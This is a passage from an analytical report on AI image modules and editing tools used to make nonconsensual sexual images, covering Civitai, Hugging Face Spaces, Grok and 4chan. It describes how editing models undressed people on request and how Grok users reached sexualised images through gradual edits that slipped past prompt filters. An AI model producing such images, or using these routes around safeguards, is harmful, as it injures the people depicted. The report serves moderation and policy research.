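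About half of the models with readable captions included at least one term from Danbooru's "sex" category. Around 5.6% included "loli" or "shota", which usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% included "rape". Tagging software may have added these words without the maker noticing, so the figures are not a count of makers who set out to produce such images. But training teaches a generator to connect caption words with pictures, so a careless choice of tagger could sexualise a module made for something else. The captions alone cannot show how often this happened.

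### Counts since the ban

The broadest later count covers eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, drew up ten categories of harmful use from the hubs' own rules, searched the hubs for 99 related keywords, and used GPT-5 to classify the results by their descriptions and sample images. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 models openly advertised for a harmful use, of which 22,806 were LoRAs. In a hand-checked sample of 500, about 88% of the harmful labels GPT-5 assigned were correct, and it assigned about 94% of the harmful labels it should have.

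About three-quarters of the models (75.74%) advertised sexual content. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, compared with earlier totals of around 34,000. Civitai's ban surely reduced the number of likeness modules on public view, but the two methods are too different to calculate the size of the drop. Hawkins and colleagues could list everything under one tag, whereas Wang and colleagues found only modules that matched their keywords. A keyword search could easily miss a module listed under an actress's name with no other telling words.

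The total of 23,947 includes sexual modules on sites that allow them, because Wang and colleagues counted a use as harmful if any of the hubs' rules prohibited or restricted it. They also separately counted different versions of a model and copies on different hubs. More than 8,000 entries came from CivArchive, a site that lists copies of models hosted elsewhere. They call the total a lower bound because keyword searches miss concealed files, but since it counts some models more than once, it is not a lower bound on the number of distinct models.

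They placed 1,105 models in a category for minors in sexual contexts. The classification is based on what the uploaders wrote and showed, so it does not establish that each file can produce CSAM, but it gives moderators an obvious place to start. They also found 16 likeness models whose makers said they had trained them on a particular content creator's social media posts. One maker listed the woman's OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit accounts as sources.

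For an updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for words that often accompany abusive models, such as "teen", "petite" and "undress", and got over 29,000 results. This is weak evidence of abuse because the search terms also included "girl" and "realistic", which are common in the names of ordinary models. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that one of these words in a name doesn't prove what a model is for.

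Their comparison of base models is more informative. On Civitai they counted 37,075 NSFW-tagged models built on the first generation of Stable Diffusion, 186 on the second, and 19,015 on a later version, SDXL. Stability AI had filtered adult images out of the second generation's training data, and Kamachee and colleagues see the low count as a sign that filtering works. But people built few models of any kind on that generation. The ratios they report imply only about 900 without an NSFW tag, compared with roughly 75,000 for the first generation. The sexual share of models is a fairer test, and it was about 17% for the second generation, 33% for the first and 41% for SDXL. These shares still favour filtering, but much less strongly than the raw counts do. Users also complained that the second generation was poor at celebrities and artists' styles, so the lack of nudity was not their only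 reason for avoiding it.

### What the uploader counts mean for account bans

A fairly small group of people supplied most of Civitai's likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts behind the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, an average of 12 each.

Banning repeat uploaders would have done far more than banning only the top account, whose 975 models made up under 3% of the total. The 1,407 accounts with more than one upload supplied 96% of the models, and the 1,397 with a single upload supplied the other 4%. If Civitai had banned every uploader straight after their first celebrity model, and none had come back, 31,635 of the models would never have appeared, leaving only 2,804. That is the best case, since in practice a moderator would take time to notice the first model.

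This makes account bans a useful addition to deleting files, especially if a hub acts on the first or second violation. However, someone who uploads a single module of an ex-girlfriend adds almost nothing to the total but may do more damage than someone who posts hundreds of modules of film stars. Nobody has measured how often one-off uploaders target people they know.

Cutting off tips would probably have achieved less. The celebrity models had earned about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Few uploaders can have been making them for the tips, though they may have earned money in other ways.

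Harmful models were less concentrated among a few accounts in the 2026 data. Wang and colleagues counted 7,372 developers with an average of about three models each, and only 14 had more than 100. Their list covers all kinds of harmful model on eight hubs, and one person may have accounts on several, so it cannot show whether the supply of likeness modules has become less concentrated.

### What metadata leaves out

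A download count shows how often people downloaded a file, but not how they used it. Someone might download a likeness module and never open it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. The images on Civitai give only a partial record of use because, as *Civiverse* points out, researchers can see only the ones users chose to post. People have good reason not to post illegal images. Paid requests are a more direct sign of what people want, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines Civitai's system for them.

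Descriptions can also be wrong about what a file does. To test this, Wang and colleagues generated images with 170 of their models and had another AI model score the results for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the models averaged 3.42, against 3.07 for the base models. This suggests the descriptions were partly accurate, but the average difference was modest, perhaps because the base models could already produce much of the same material.

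The opposite error, a harmful module with an innocent description, is harder to count. Wang and colleagues found 66 models with disguised words in their names, such as "P_or_n", but a human reader can see through these disguises. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) warns that uploaders may not disclose that a LoRA contains a real person's identity or sexual material. There is often little information to check a description against. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) surveyed a large hub and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter of the LoRAs.

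All of these counts omit modules that never reach a public hub. Hawkins and colleagues expected many people to train modules at home and keep them or share them privately, and they thought this especially likely for CSAM. The public total could therefore fall because people had stopped making likeness modules or because they had stopped posting them where researchers could see.

Downloads don't measure harm either. A module of a famous actress may have 10,000 downloads, many of them by people who made nothing sexual with it. A module of a schoolteacher may have only three, all by people who know her, and would rank near the bottom of a list sorted by downloads.

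## What users ask for and what hosted tools produce

People who can't make a picture or module themselves sometimes pay someone else to do it, and they have to describe what they want. Civitai has run a public system of such requests, called bounties. A user posts a request, usually with example images, and offers Buzz. Other users submit entries, and the requester awards the Buzz to one or more of them. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 bounties dated from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025, which were nearly all of those publicly visible.

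### Paid requests on Civitai

Most of the bounties (2,984, or 62%) were for LoRAs, while 1,475 (30%) were for images. The winner of a LoRA bounty hands over a file that the requester can reuse or publish. Payments averaged only $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, although some requesters discussed paying extra outside the system.

Ghosh and colleagues gave each request, or bounty, the highest Civitai rating among its example images. By this measure, 43% of bounties were adult-rated (R, X or XXX), and 17% included at least one XXX image. Not all the adult-rated bounties were sexual, because Civitai also gives an R for graphic violence. OpenAI's moderation software agreed with the labels on 77% of bounties, or 84% if R counted as safe, so a good part of the disagreement concerned the mildest adult category.

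Some people attach clean images and describe the explicit part in the text. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 read the 2,752 bounties with clean images and sort them by theme, after checking its judgement against a human's on a sample of 150. This raised the adult share to 48%. By September 2024, adult requests made up more than half of each week's bounties, and their share was still growing.

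GPT-4.1 also flagged 315 of the clean bounties as requests for a real person, and a human reviewer rejected 16 of them. The method was weaker for adult-rated bounties because OpenAI's models would not process very explicit images, so GPT-4.1 classified these bounties from their titles and descriptions alone. It flagged 31, and the reviewer confirmed 24. In total, 323 bounties, or 6.7% of all bounties, were confirmed requests for real people. The adult-rated count is probably too low, since GPT-4.1 could have missed a request that showed an actress's face without naming her. The other 299 requests carry some risk too, since a LoRA trained on clothed portraits can also generate nudes.

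Of the 323 requests, 289 were for likenesses of women and 31 for likenesses of men. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers and other public figures. Three requesters claimed to be asking for their own likeness. A fourth said the woman in the pictures was their wife after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai gave other users no way to check these claims.

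Ghosh and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how far a few people dominated the requests:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of requesters and xᵢ is the number of bounties that requester i posted. The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of requesters. G is 0 if everyone posted the same number and approaches 1 if one person out of many posted everything. If three people post one request each and a fourth posts five, G is 24/64, or 0.375.

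The coefficient was 0.37 for adult bounties, 0.41 for the rest and 0.45 for requests for real people. The most active fifth of requesters posted 49%, 53% and 56% of the bounties in these groups. The differences are modest, and the highest value is based on only 323 requests. Uploading looks more concentrated than requesting. Hawkins and colleagues' counts of celebrity models on Civitai imply a coefficient of at least 0.46 for uploaders. That minimum assumes, unrealistically, that every account with several uploads posted the same number. Banning the busiest requesters would therefore probably achieve less than banning the busiest uploaders.

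Civitai put a notice on some bounties for real people. The notice limited entries to work-safe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the clean requests (256 of 299) but only 58.3% of the explicit ones (14 of 24). The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few explicit requests. Five more notices would have raised the second figure to 79%. Still, the 14 explicit requests with a notice are a sign of weak enforcement. Civitai's software or the requester had already identified them as involving a real person, yet they stayed up beside example images of a kind the notice prohibited.

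Civitai banned bounties for real people's likenesses in August 2024, nine months before it banned such likenesses across the site. Users kept posting requests after the bounty ban, and Ghosh and colleagues could still find both explicit and non-explicit ones on the site when they wrote their study.

### Testing the Spaces on Hugging Face

Users of an image-editing Space on Hugging Face don't need a bounty hunter, who may take days to deliver or may refuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined whether the creators of these Spaces had installed safeguards, whether the underlying models would edit an image to undress someone, and what users asked for.

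On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the Spaces that output images or video. They report that 3% showed evidence of checking their outputs, and that none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Most of those that checked outputs used Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The 3% is about 15 Spaces, based on the total of nearly 500 given in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

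GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. A code review can also miss safeguards elsewhere, for instance when a Space sends the user's request to an outside service with its own filter. The 3% figure therefore doesn't measure what share of Spaces would refuse a harmful request, so the researchers needed to test some models directly.

Researchers tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking placed highest. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain instruction to undress her. Seven complied. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed no real person, but an editing model has no obvious way to treat a photograph of a real woman differently. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

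The researchers chose these nine models for their prominence, so the 78% figure mainly describes what a visitor to Hugging Face is likely to find first. The sample is too small and selective to show what share of all editing models there will undress people. It's also unclear how safe the other two models are. A model that fails on one instruction may comply with a differently worded one, or with the same one on a second attempt, since each generation starts from different random noise.

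### A week of logged requests

Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own editing Spaces to find out what people used such tools for. The Spaces logged each picture and prompt and returned only an error message. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 submissions from one week, in 33 languages. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by a few.

| Requests | Published share | Approximate number |
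|---|---|---|
| All | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Sexualising a person in the user's picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

In about 61% of the logged submissions, users tried to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a picture. About 95% of the people they targeted were women. The other submissions included ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

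To limit their exposure to the material, the researchers used Gemma 4, a Google model that can process both images and text, to label it. They checked some of the labels by hand but published no accuracy figure. That omission probably matters little for the 73%, since it is usually obvious whether a request is sexual, but age is harder to judge. If Gemma mislabelled just 2% of the adults in the sexual requests as minors, that would account for about 15 of the 53. It could also have mislabelled older teenagers as adults.

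The log also can't show how many people made the requests, because the researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses. Someone who got an error message might well have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would count separately. If people with sexual requests were more persistent than people restoring family photographs, the 73% would be too high.

Bouchaud and Semenzin instead call the figure a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. Spaces advertised as sexual surely get a larger share of sexual requests. But a typical image-editing Space might get a smaller share than theirs did, especially if people whose requests had failed elsewhere were trying every new tool they could find. One week of data from a few unknown Spaces can't settle this, but it is enough to show that ordinary-looking editing tools receive large numbers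 of sexual requests.

Also, not all 655 requests would necessarily have produced NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they could not tell how many of the unfamiliar people in the pictures were real rather than AI-generated. But the problem would be small only if almost everyone in the log were AI-generated, and there is no particular reason to think that.

The experiment raised ethical problems of its own because the researchers deceived users and collected sexual requests about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers argue that it was proportionate. They generated no images, did nothing to encourage sexual requests, told users not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to, and informed Hugging Face before publishing. They say no user is identifiable, but that assurance covers only the people who sent the requests, not the people in the photographs, whose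 faces were part of the data. They also printed several requests word for word, including two about children, to show how degrading they were, though a description would have made the same point with less risk of giving other users ideas.

### Hugging Face's reply and the case for filters

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted and told WIRED it was working on the problem. But it said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. The Joint Economic Committee's letter records both statements.

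Bouchaud disagrees, and complained to WIRED that the platform itself had no safeguards and that most developers preferred not to add any, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026). AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to run central filters on prompts, uploaded photographs and finished images.

Hugging Face may be right that a single filter for every Space would be difficult to build. Each Space is a separate program with its own code, and the filter would have to find the prompt and the picture in each one. But the company could require image-editing Spaces to run a standard output check as a condition of appearing in search results. The few authors who already use the safety checker have shown that a Space can include one.

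Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced an image. They estimated that about 3% resulted in a sexualised image of a real person without consent. In 54% of those cases the user asked for a sexualised outfit, and in 42% the user asked to remove clothing or increase nudity. Some requests did both. Users often reached the result through a series of small edits to clothing or pose, so a filter that checks each prompt for words like "naked" would miss many of them. A check on the finished image, ideally against the original photograph, is more likely to catch them. Grok's record also shows that a company can control every request to its model and still fail to stop abuse.

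On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its findings, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face. She asked how the company had reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had since identified as capable of producing NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried platform-wide filtering and, if so, what technical limits had stopped it. Finally, she asked how Hugging Face divides responsibility with Space authors and model developers, and how victims can report a tool. Hassan set a deadline of 20 August. The filtering question is the most useful for judging the company's defence, because a failed attempt would be much better evidence that filtering is impossible than an assertion alone.

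Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission announced it was examining the findings. The Commission cited the Digital Services Act and provisions of the AI Act that were about to take effect. The EU was also close to adopting its ban on nudification systems.

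On 5 August, Bouchaud and Semenzin also proposed automatically testing whether apps can generate NCII. AI Forensics had built a prototype that does this and had used it to find Hugging Face Spaces that could. Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that this proves the approach feasible and that using it would substantially reduce the risk.

The proposal partly avoids the company's objection, because it tests each tool from outside without requiring anyone to inspect every user's request. It should also be easier than the module testing for which Civitai lacked hardware, since a working Space is already running and the tester need only submit a synthetic portrait. The company would have to repeat the test with new pictures, because an author can change a Space's code after it passes or write code that recognises the test picture. It would also have to decide what to do with a general-purpose editor that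 failed. Deleting the editor would take a useful tool away from people who restore photographs, but they could keep using it if the company instead required the author to add an output filter.

### Why listings show celebrities and requests show private people

Only 39 of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged showed anyone recognisable, so recognisable people appeared in at most 6% of the 655 requests that sexualised someone. Hub listings, such as those that Hawkins and colleagues counted, give the different impression that celebrities are the main targets.

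The same contrast exists within a single community. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Over 41 days from 27 January 2026, the researchers collected 80,366 posts and identified 24,105 synthetic sexual items (15,902 images and 8,203 videos). Non-celebrities were the target in 55.8% of these items and in 75% of requests (12,615 of 16,876). But 98.6% of the 864 openly sexual likeness LoRAs they examined from the board depicted female celebrities. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros and Butler, 2026) similarly found that users had shared 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities in 4chan comments from June to November 2025.

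The most likely explanation is that people publish modules for others to reuse, and few strangers want a module of someone's colleague. Publishing one could also expose its maker. Someone targeting a colleague has more reason to ask for a few pictures, preferably anonymously, than to publish a module. Actresses also have far more public photographs to train on than most private people.

Researchers' methods widen the gap, since searches by name and tag favour famous people. Request boards may underrepresent celebrities, because people rarely need to ask for pictures of them when plenty are already online. Some people who fulfilled requests on 4chan also refused to make images of celebrities. A few asked requesters for the target's name and their relationship to her, which compounded the abuse by further invading her privacy.

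The Civitai bounties fit this explanation well. They are requests, but they are all public and mostly for reusable modules, and the real people in them were mainly actors. On Grok, where users asked for single edits but in public, Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, 23.9% as celebrities and 25.1% as content creators.

| Where | What people asked for | Who could see the request | Who the targets were |
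|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai bounties (Ghosh and colleagues) | Mostly LoRAs | Anyone, with a username | Mostly actors and other public figures |
| Grok on X (Fontana and colleagues) | Edited pictures | Anyone, with a username | 22.7% private individuals |
| 4chan (Cui and colleagues) | Pictures and videos | Anyone, usually without a name | 75% non-celebrities |
| Hugging Face Spaces (Bouchaud and Semenzin) | Edited pictures | Apparently only the Space's operator | 3.6% of all requests showed recognisable people |

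These figures use different definitions, so the exact percentages aren't comparable. An unrecognised person is also not necessarily a private one. Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity and had two AI agents apply the rule. The system classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If all 12 errors had been celebrities it failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities among the items would be closer to 44% than to 56%, and celebrities would be the majority. The result for requests is more robust, because an error of that size would still leave non-celebrities at over 60%.

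The 55.8% is a share of images and videos, and private people probably make up a larger share of the individuals targeted. Private people usually appeared in only a few items each, while celebrities tended to appear repeatedly, with the ten most popular accounting for 16% of all celebrity items.

Cui and colleagues describe their results as a shift because earlier studies had found that only 4.7% of targets were non-celebrities. But much of that earlier work covered MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets. A board without that rule would have shown more private people at any time. Easier tools may well have increased abuse of private individuals, but comparing these two sites can't show by how much.

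### Whether one photograph can replace a module

Training a likeness module takes about 20 photographs, while an editing model or a video model that animates a still picture needs only one. Someone who wants a fake nude of a person they know therefore has little reason to train a module. If an online service runs the model, they also don't need skill or a good graphics card. Medeiros and Butler found links to 54 commercial nudification apps on Reddit, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image.

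The 4chan data offer some support for the idea that modules now matter more for celebrities than for private people. Among fully AI-generated images, the base model SDXL accounted for 36.4% of those showing celebrities and 18.2% of those showing non-celebrities. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many ready-made celebrity LoRAs for SDXL. This is plausible, but their detection software identified only the base model, so it could not confirm that a particular image used a LoRA.

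The difference between celebrities and non-celebrities was smaller for videos. Wan, an open video model, produced 61.0% of celebrity videos and 70.7% of non-celebrity videos. Its users can supply one photograph as a starting frame and describe what should happen next, so a famous target offers no technical advantage. Non-celebrities were the target in 60% of videos and 53% of images.

Modules remain convenient for depicting celebrities because someone else has usually done the training already. A module trained on many angles of a face can also place the person in new scenes, while a tool working from a single photograph has to fill in the angles it lacks. The bounty data end in January 2025, almost a year before Grok's image-editing feature arrived, so they cannot show whether demand for likeness modules has fallen since then. Nobody has yet followed a group of users to see whether they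 gave up modules for one-photo tools.

One-photo tools can also depend on other modules. Of 1,451 openly sexual models shared on the 4chan board, 587 were for a particular scene or type of person rather than a specific person. Wan's developers report that they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but users can restore the missing abilities with further training. A hub that bans every likeness module but hosts these sexual add-ons may therefore still supply part of what a user needs to turn a classmate's photograph into a pornographic video.

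## What happened when likeness modules were removed

Civitai hosted likeness modules for two and a half years before it began deleting them in May 2025, within days of announcing a ban. The deletions offer the best chance so far to see whether removing modules from a large hub reduces abuse or just moves it elsewhere, although they weren't designed as an experiment and several other things changed at about the same time.

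### From the April rules to the July restrictions

Payment processors, the firms that handle card transactions for websites, put pressure on Civitai. Civitai (2025) told its users that in January processors had ordered it to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments. On 23 April the company first tried a smaller concession by banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, 404 Media reported. It also stopped creators earning from content that showed real people but left the likeness modules online.

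Copying began almost at once. Wang and colleagues found that 62% of the harmful models in their data with a creation date in April 2025 were on an archive site, and that 79% of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April. They call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of platform. But they also report that every model they found on the archive was copied from another hub, and it seems unlikely that so many makers independently moved on the same day. A bulk import by a few people fits the data better, and it would have left the originals in place.

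The April rules did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai warned in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it would lose card payments that Friday. The processor withdrew a day early, on 22 May, without warning, and users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Civitai said some payment companies regard generative-AI sites as high risk, especially if they allow adult content, even when that content is legal and moderated.

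Civitai's announcement of the ban on real people's likenesses is also dated 22 May. The ban extended to fan art of characters played by a recognisable actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) mentions the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing NCII that President Trump had signed three days earlier. The more immediate reason it gives is that specialist payment firms would not continue talks unless Civitai removed this material that week. So the ban was an attempt to secure a new payment processor after the old one had already decided to leave.

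Civitai had promised uploaders a short period of access before it deleted their modules. Some users had been organising since early May to save copies, but *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that many modules disappeared sooner than these users expected. One archivist said that "many thousands" could not be backed up. In a Telegram channel for nonconsensual AI pornography, a prolific maker complained that the removals had affected them badly. Maiberg still doubted that the ban would slow such makers down for long, because the original uploaders could post their modules on competing sites.

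In July, 404 Media reported that at least 50,000 likeness models had been deleted, based on records from Wagner and Cetinic. The two researchers had counted 33,804 in January. Hawkins and colleagues had observed a rate of about 2,400 new celebrity models a month in December. At that rate, the total would have reached roughly 44,000 by late May. Either uploads had sped up again or the later list included models that the January count had missed.

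Many Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, which let them import their modules directly. That option lasted about seven weeks. On 11 July Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict pornography and content based on real-world celebrities within 72 hours, and it switched off the import feature. 404 Media quotes the company as blaming that feature for drawing it into the controversy over real people on Civitai. Tensor.Art also cited requirements from credit card organisations and regulators.

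### The copies on Hugging Face

404 Media found that by mid-July more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face under generic names. Visitors to these pages could not tell whom a module depicted, or that it depicted anyone. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of deleted models with their names, former Civitai addresses and file hashes. Renaming a file does not change its hash, so the list could be used to match a generically named upload to the module of a particular person. Most of the people were female celebrities. Two modules depicted Vladimir Putin, and the reporter pointed out that someone might want those for satire.

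Transformer checked more than a week after that report and found the models still online. Just before publication, it sent Hugging Face the addresses of everything it had reviewed, including the openly pornographic celebrity models. By 24 July the company had removed some of these models but not all, and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A brief further search turned up many more models from the same accounts. Hugging Face's head of communications said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and encouraged people to report it.

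Some of this material was on Hugging Face before Civitai's purge. One model, which produced sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress, had been there for almost five months, so someone had uploaded it well before the May ban. The ban added to a moderation problem that Hugging Face already had.

A small number of people did much of the copying. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files behind harmful models on the archive to 942 Hugging Face repositories (project folders), which belonged to only 424 accounts. Two of the repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files. About 80% of the 942 had no description or an empty one, and only 12% carried the hub's label for adult content. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and nobody is likely to report a file if its page doesn't indicate what it does. But a few hundred accounts are few enough to investigate, and banning them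 after the first reports would probably have achieved more than deleting the individual files on a journalist's list.

Some modules stayed up without any disguise. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in or around politics. The targets included the former official, sitting members of Congress and a top American judge. Many of the women were close to the Republican Party or the political right. The filenames tied the LoRAs to a base model used mainly for pornography, and none of the LoRAs was behind an age check.

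By then Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress. It had also taken down some or all of the content from the accounts in the 2025 investigation, but most of those accounts still existed. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the political LoRAs and had received no reply by publication. The following month WIRED still found models on the site that could sexualise named celebrities and politicians. Nothing connects the political LoRAs to the files that Civitai deleted, and new makers may have uploaded them directly to Hugging Face.

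### Why one in ten is not a displacement rate

If Civitai deleted 50,000 models and 5,000 reappeared, it is tempting to conclude that the ban was 90% effective. But the number of files that reappear is not the same as the amount of abuse that moves. A displacement rate would be:

D = (extra use elsewhere because of the ban) / (use lost on Civitai)

Suppose that each month Civitai's ban ended 100,000 uses of likeness modules but led to 60,000 extra uses elsewhere. The displacement rate would be 60%, and the ban would have prevented 40,000 uses a month. Neither figure is known for the real ban, and counting re-uploaded files doesn't provide them.

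One in ten is certainly too low an estimate of how many modules survived. A hash identifies only exact copies, so it misses modules that someone has retrained, converted to another format or merged into a full model. The figure also covers only one hub and leaves out private exchanges and copies that the archiving project had not recorded. Before the ban, people had downloaded the average celebrity module more than 400 times, so almost every deleted module must still be on somebody's computer.

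The same figure could overestimate displaced use, because an unnamed copy in a folder with thousands of others probably attracts far fewer people than the original did. It could also be an underestimate if the archivists saved the most popular modules first, since 5,000 well-chosen files might satisfy much more than a tenth of the demand. And people can find substitutes without re-uploading anything, by training a new module or using an image editor of the kind that Stan reported on.

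Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the 8,318 harmful models on the archive, or 12%, were no longer on Civitai but remained available. This is the share of the archive's harmful models that Civitai had removed, whereas the 404 Media figures give the share of removed models that reappeared, so it does not confirm them. The 997 also include harmful models of every kind, most of them probably not likenesses.

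### What the ban probably changed

Since the ban destroyed few modules, most of its effect must have come from making them harder to find and use. Before May 2025, someone could search Civitai for an actress's name, compare the previews and download counts, and choose the best module. An ordinary visitor to Hugging Face could do none of this with the re-uploaded copies. That difficulty may well stop someone acting on impulse, though not a committed maker who knew the archivists.

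The ban also took away the recognition that creators got for likeness modules. Wagner and Cetinic describe a Civitai leaderboard for creators of celebrity modules, a category that included YouTubers and Instagram users with little public profile. Creators who enjoyed climbing such a ranking had less reason to upload the same work anonymously.

Losing Civitai's one-click generator probably mattered less for NCII. Civitai had never allowed sexual images of real people, so users already made them on their own computers or rented machines, as Maiberg had seen them explain to each other. People who cannot do this can use hosted services. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 harmful models on two commercial services that run models on request, though they could not measure how often customers used these models.

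Income is the weakest candidate, because tips on celebrity modules had come to only a few cents each. Makers earn larger sums outside the hubs, through business that ending payments on Civitai does not stop. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 related models, mainly of pornography and fictional characters, whose makers advertised 914 completed commissions through shared documents.

Researchers could test these guesses with before-and-after data, some of which Civitai must hold. The company could publish weekly counts of searches for real people's names and downloads of likeness modules up to the ban, along with the number of people who tried to upload or find these modules afterwards. Hugging Face could count downloads of the files that match the deleted ones. Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as modules of cartoon characters, which were affected by the same loss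 of card payments but not by the likeness ban. To learn whether abuse fell beyond Civitai, they would need an outside measure, such as the number of new fakes posted to a fixed set of forums.

### A forum study with a comparison group

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest study to such a test. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and the MrDeepfakes marketplace closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether people then posted fewer sexual fakes on three other forums.

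They used a method called synthetic control. For each forum, they combined the weekly activity in its other pornographic sections into an estimate of what would have happened in the section for fakes without the two events:

Ŷ_t = w₁Y₁,t + w₂Y₂,t + … + w_nY_n,t

Each Y is the activity in one comparison section in week t. The researchers chose weights w that are never negative, add up to 1, and make the estimate closely follow the real section before 28 April. The gap between the real and estimated figures after that date is the estimated effect. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had affected it, and ranked the sections by how sharply each diverged from its own estimate.

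| Section | Average weekly gap after 28 April 2025 | Rank of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan request board: posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |

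The sections with the sharpest changes in activity saw increases, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved abuse around without suppressing it. Their data do not establish that abuse moved, because the researchers did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites, and on Website A the increase began in March, before either event. They suggest that users there may have anticipated the new law or reacted to a British one. The 4chan result is also less certain than its size suggests, because a given section would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten.

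The comparison sections have a more basic problem. Image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased the number of AI fakes but not the number of, say, amateur photographs. That growth would be wrongly counted as an effect of the law and the closure. Still, it seems safe to say that neither event caused a visible collapse in fakes on these forums.

The study provides less evidence about modules because it counts posts, and a post made with a likeness module looks the same in the data as one made with an image editor. Civitai's ban also fell within the 23 weeks after 28 April, so any effect it had is mixed with the others. The loss of celebrity modules might have shown most clearly in the "Celebrities" category, where posts did fall below the estimate. But seven other categories had sharper breaks with no such cause, and the researchers warn that users may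 have changed how they tagged their posts.

A later closure raises the possibility that people move to places where nobody can count them. 4chan shut its request board in May 2026, the same month that platforms' removal duties under the Take It Down Act took effect. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* found over 36,000 posts about AI image-making on another board between 20 May and 8 September. Discussion increased in late June and peaked in early August, and some users said they wanted to make sexual fakes privately. However, the search terms also matched ordinary technical discussion, and the data start after the closure, so they can't be compared with earlier activity.

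Figures for Civitai itself are scarce. One user's analysis, *Beyond the Peak* (2025), reports that the number of published images fell 11%, from 6.15 million in March 2025 to 5.50 million in June. The count includes every kind of image, not only likenesses, and the effects of the April rules, the payment cut-off and the ban can't be separated. Later months would be even harder to interpret, because Wagner and Cetinic note that British users lost access to the site in 2025, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would be removed from its generator at the end of July.

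### Payment companies as enforcers

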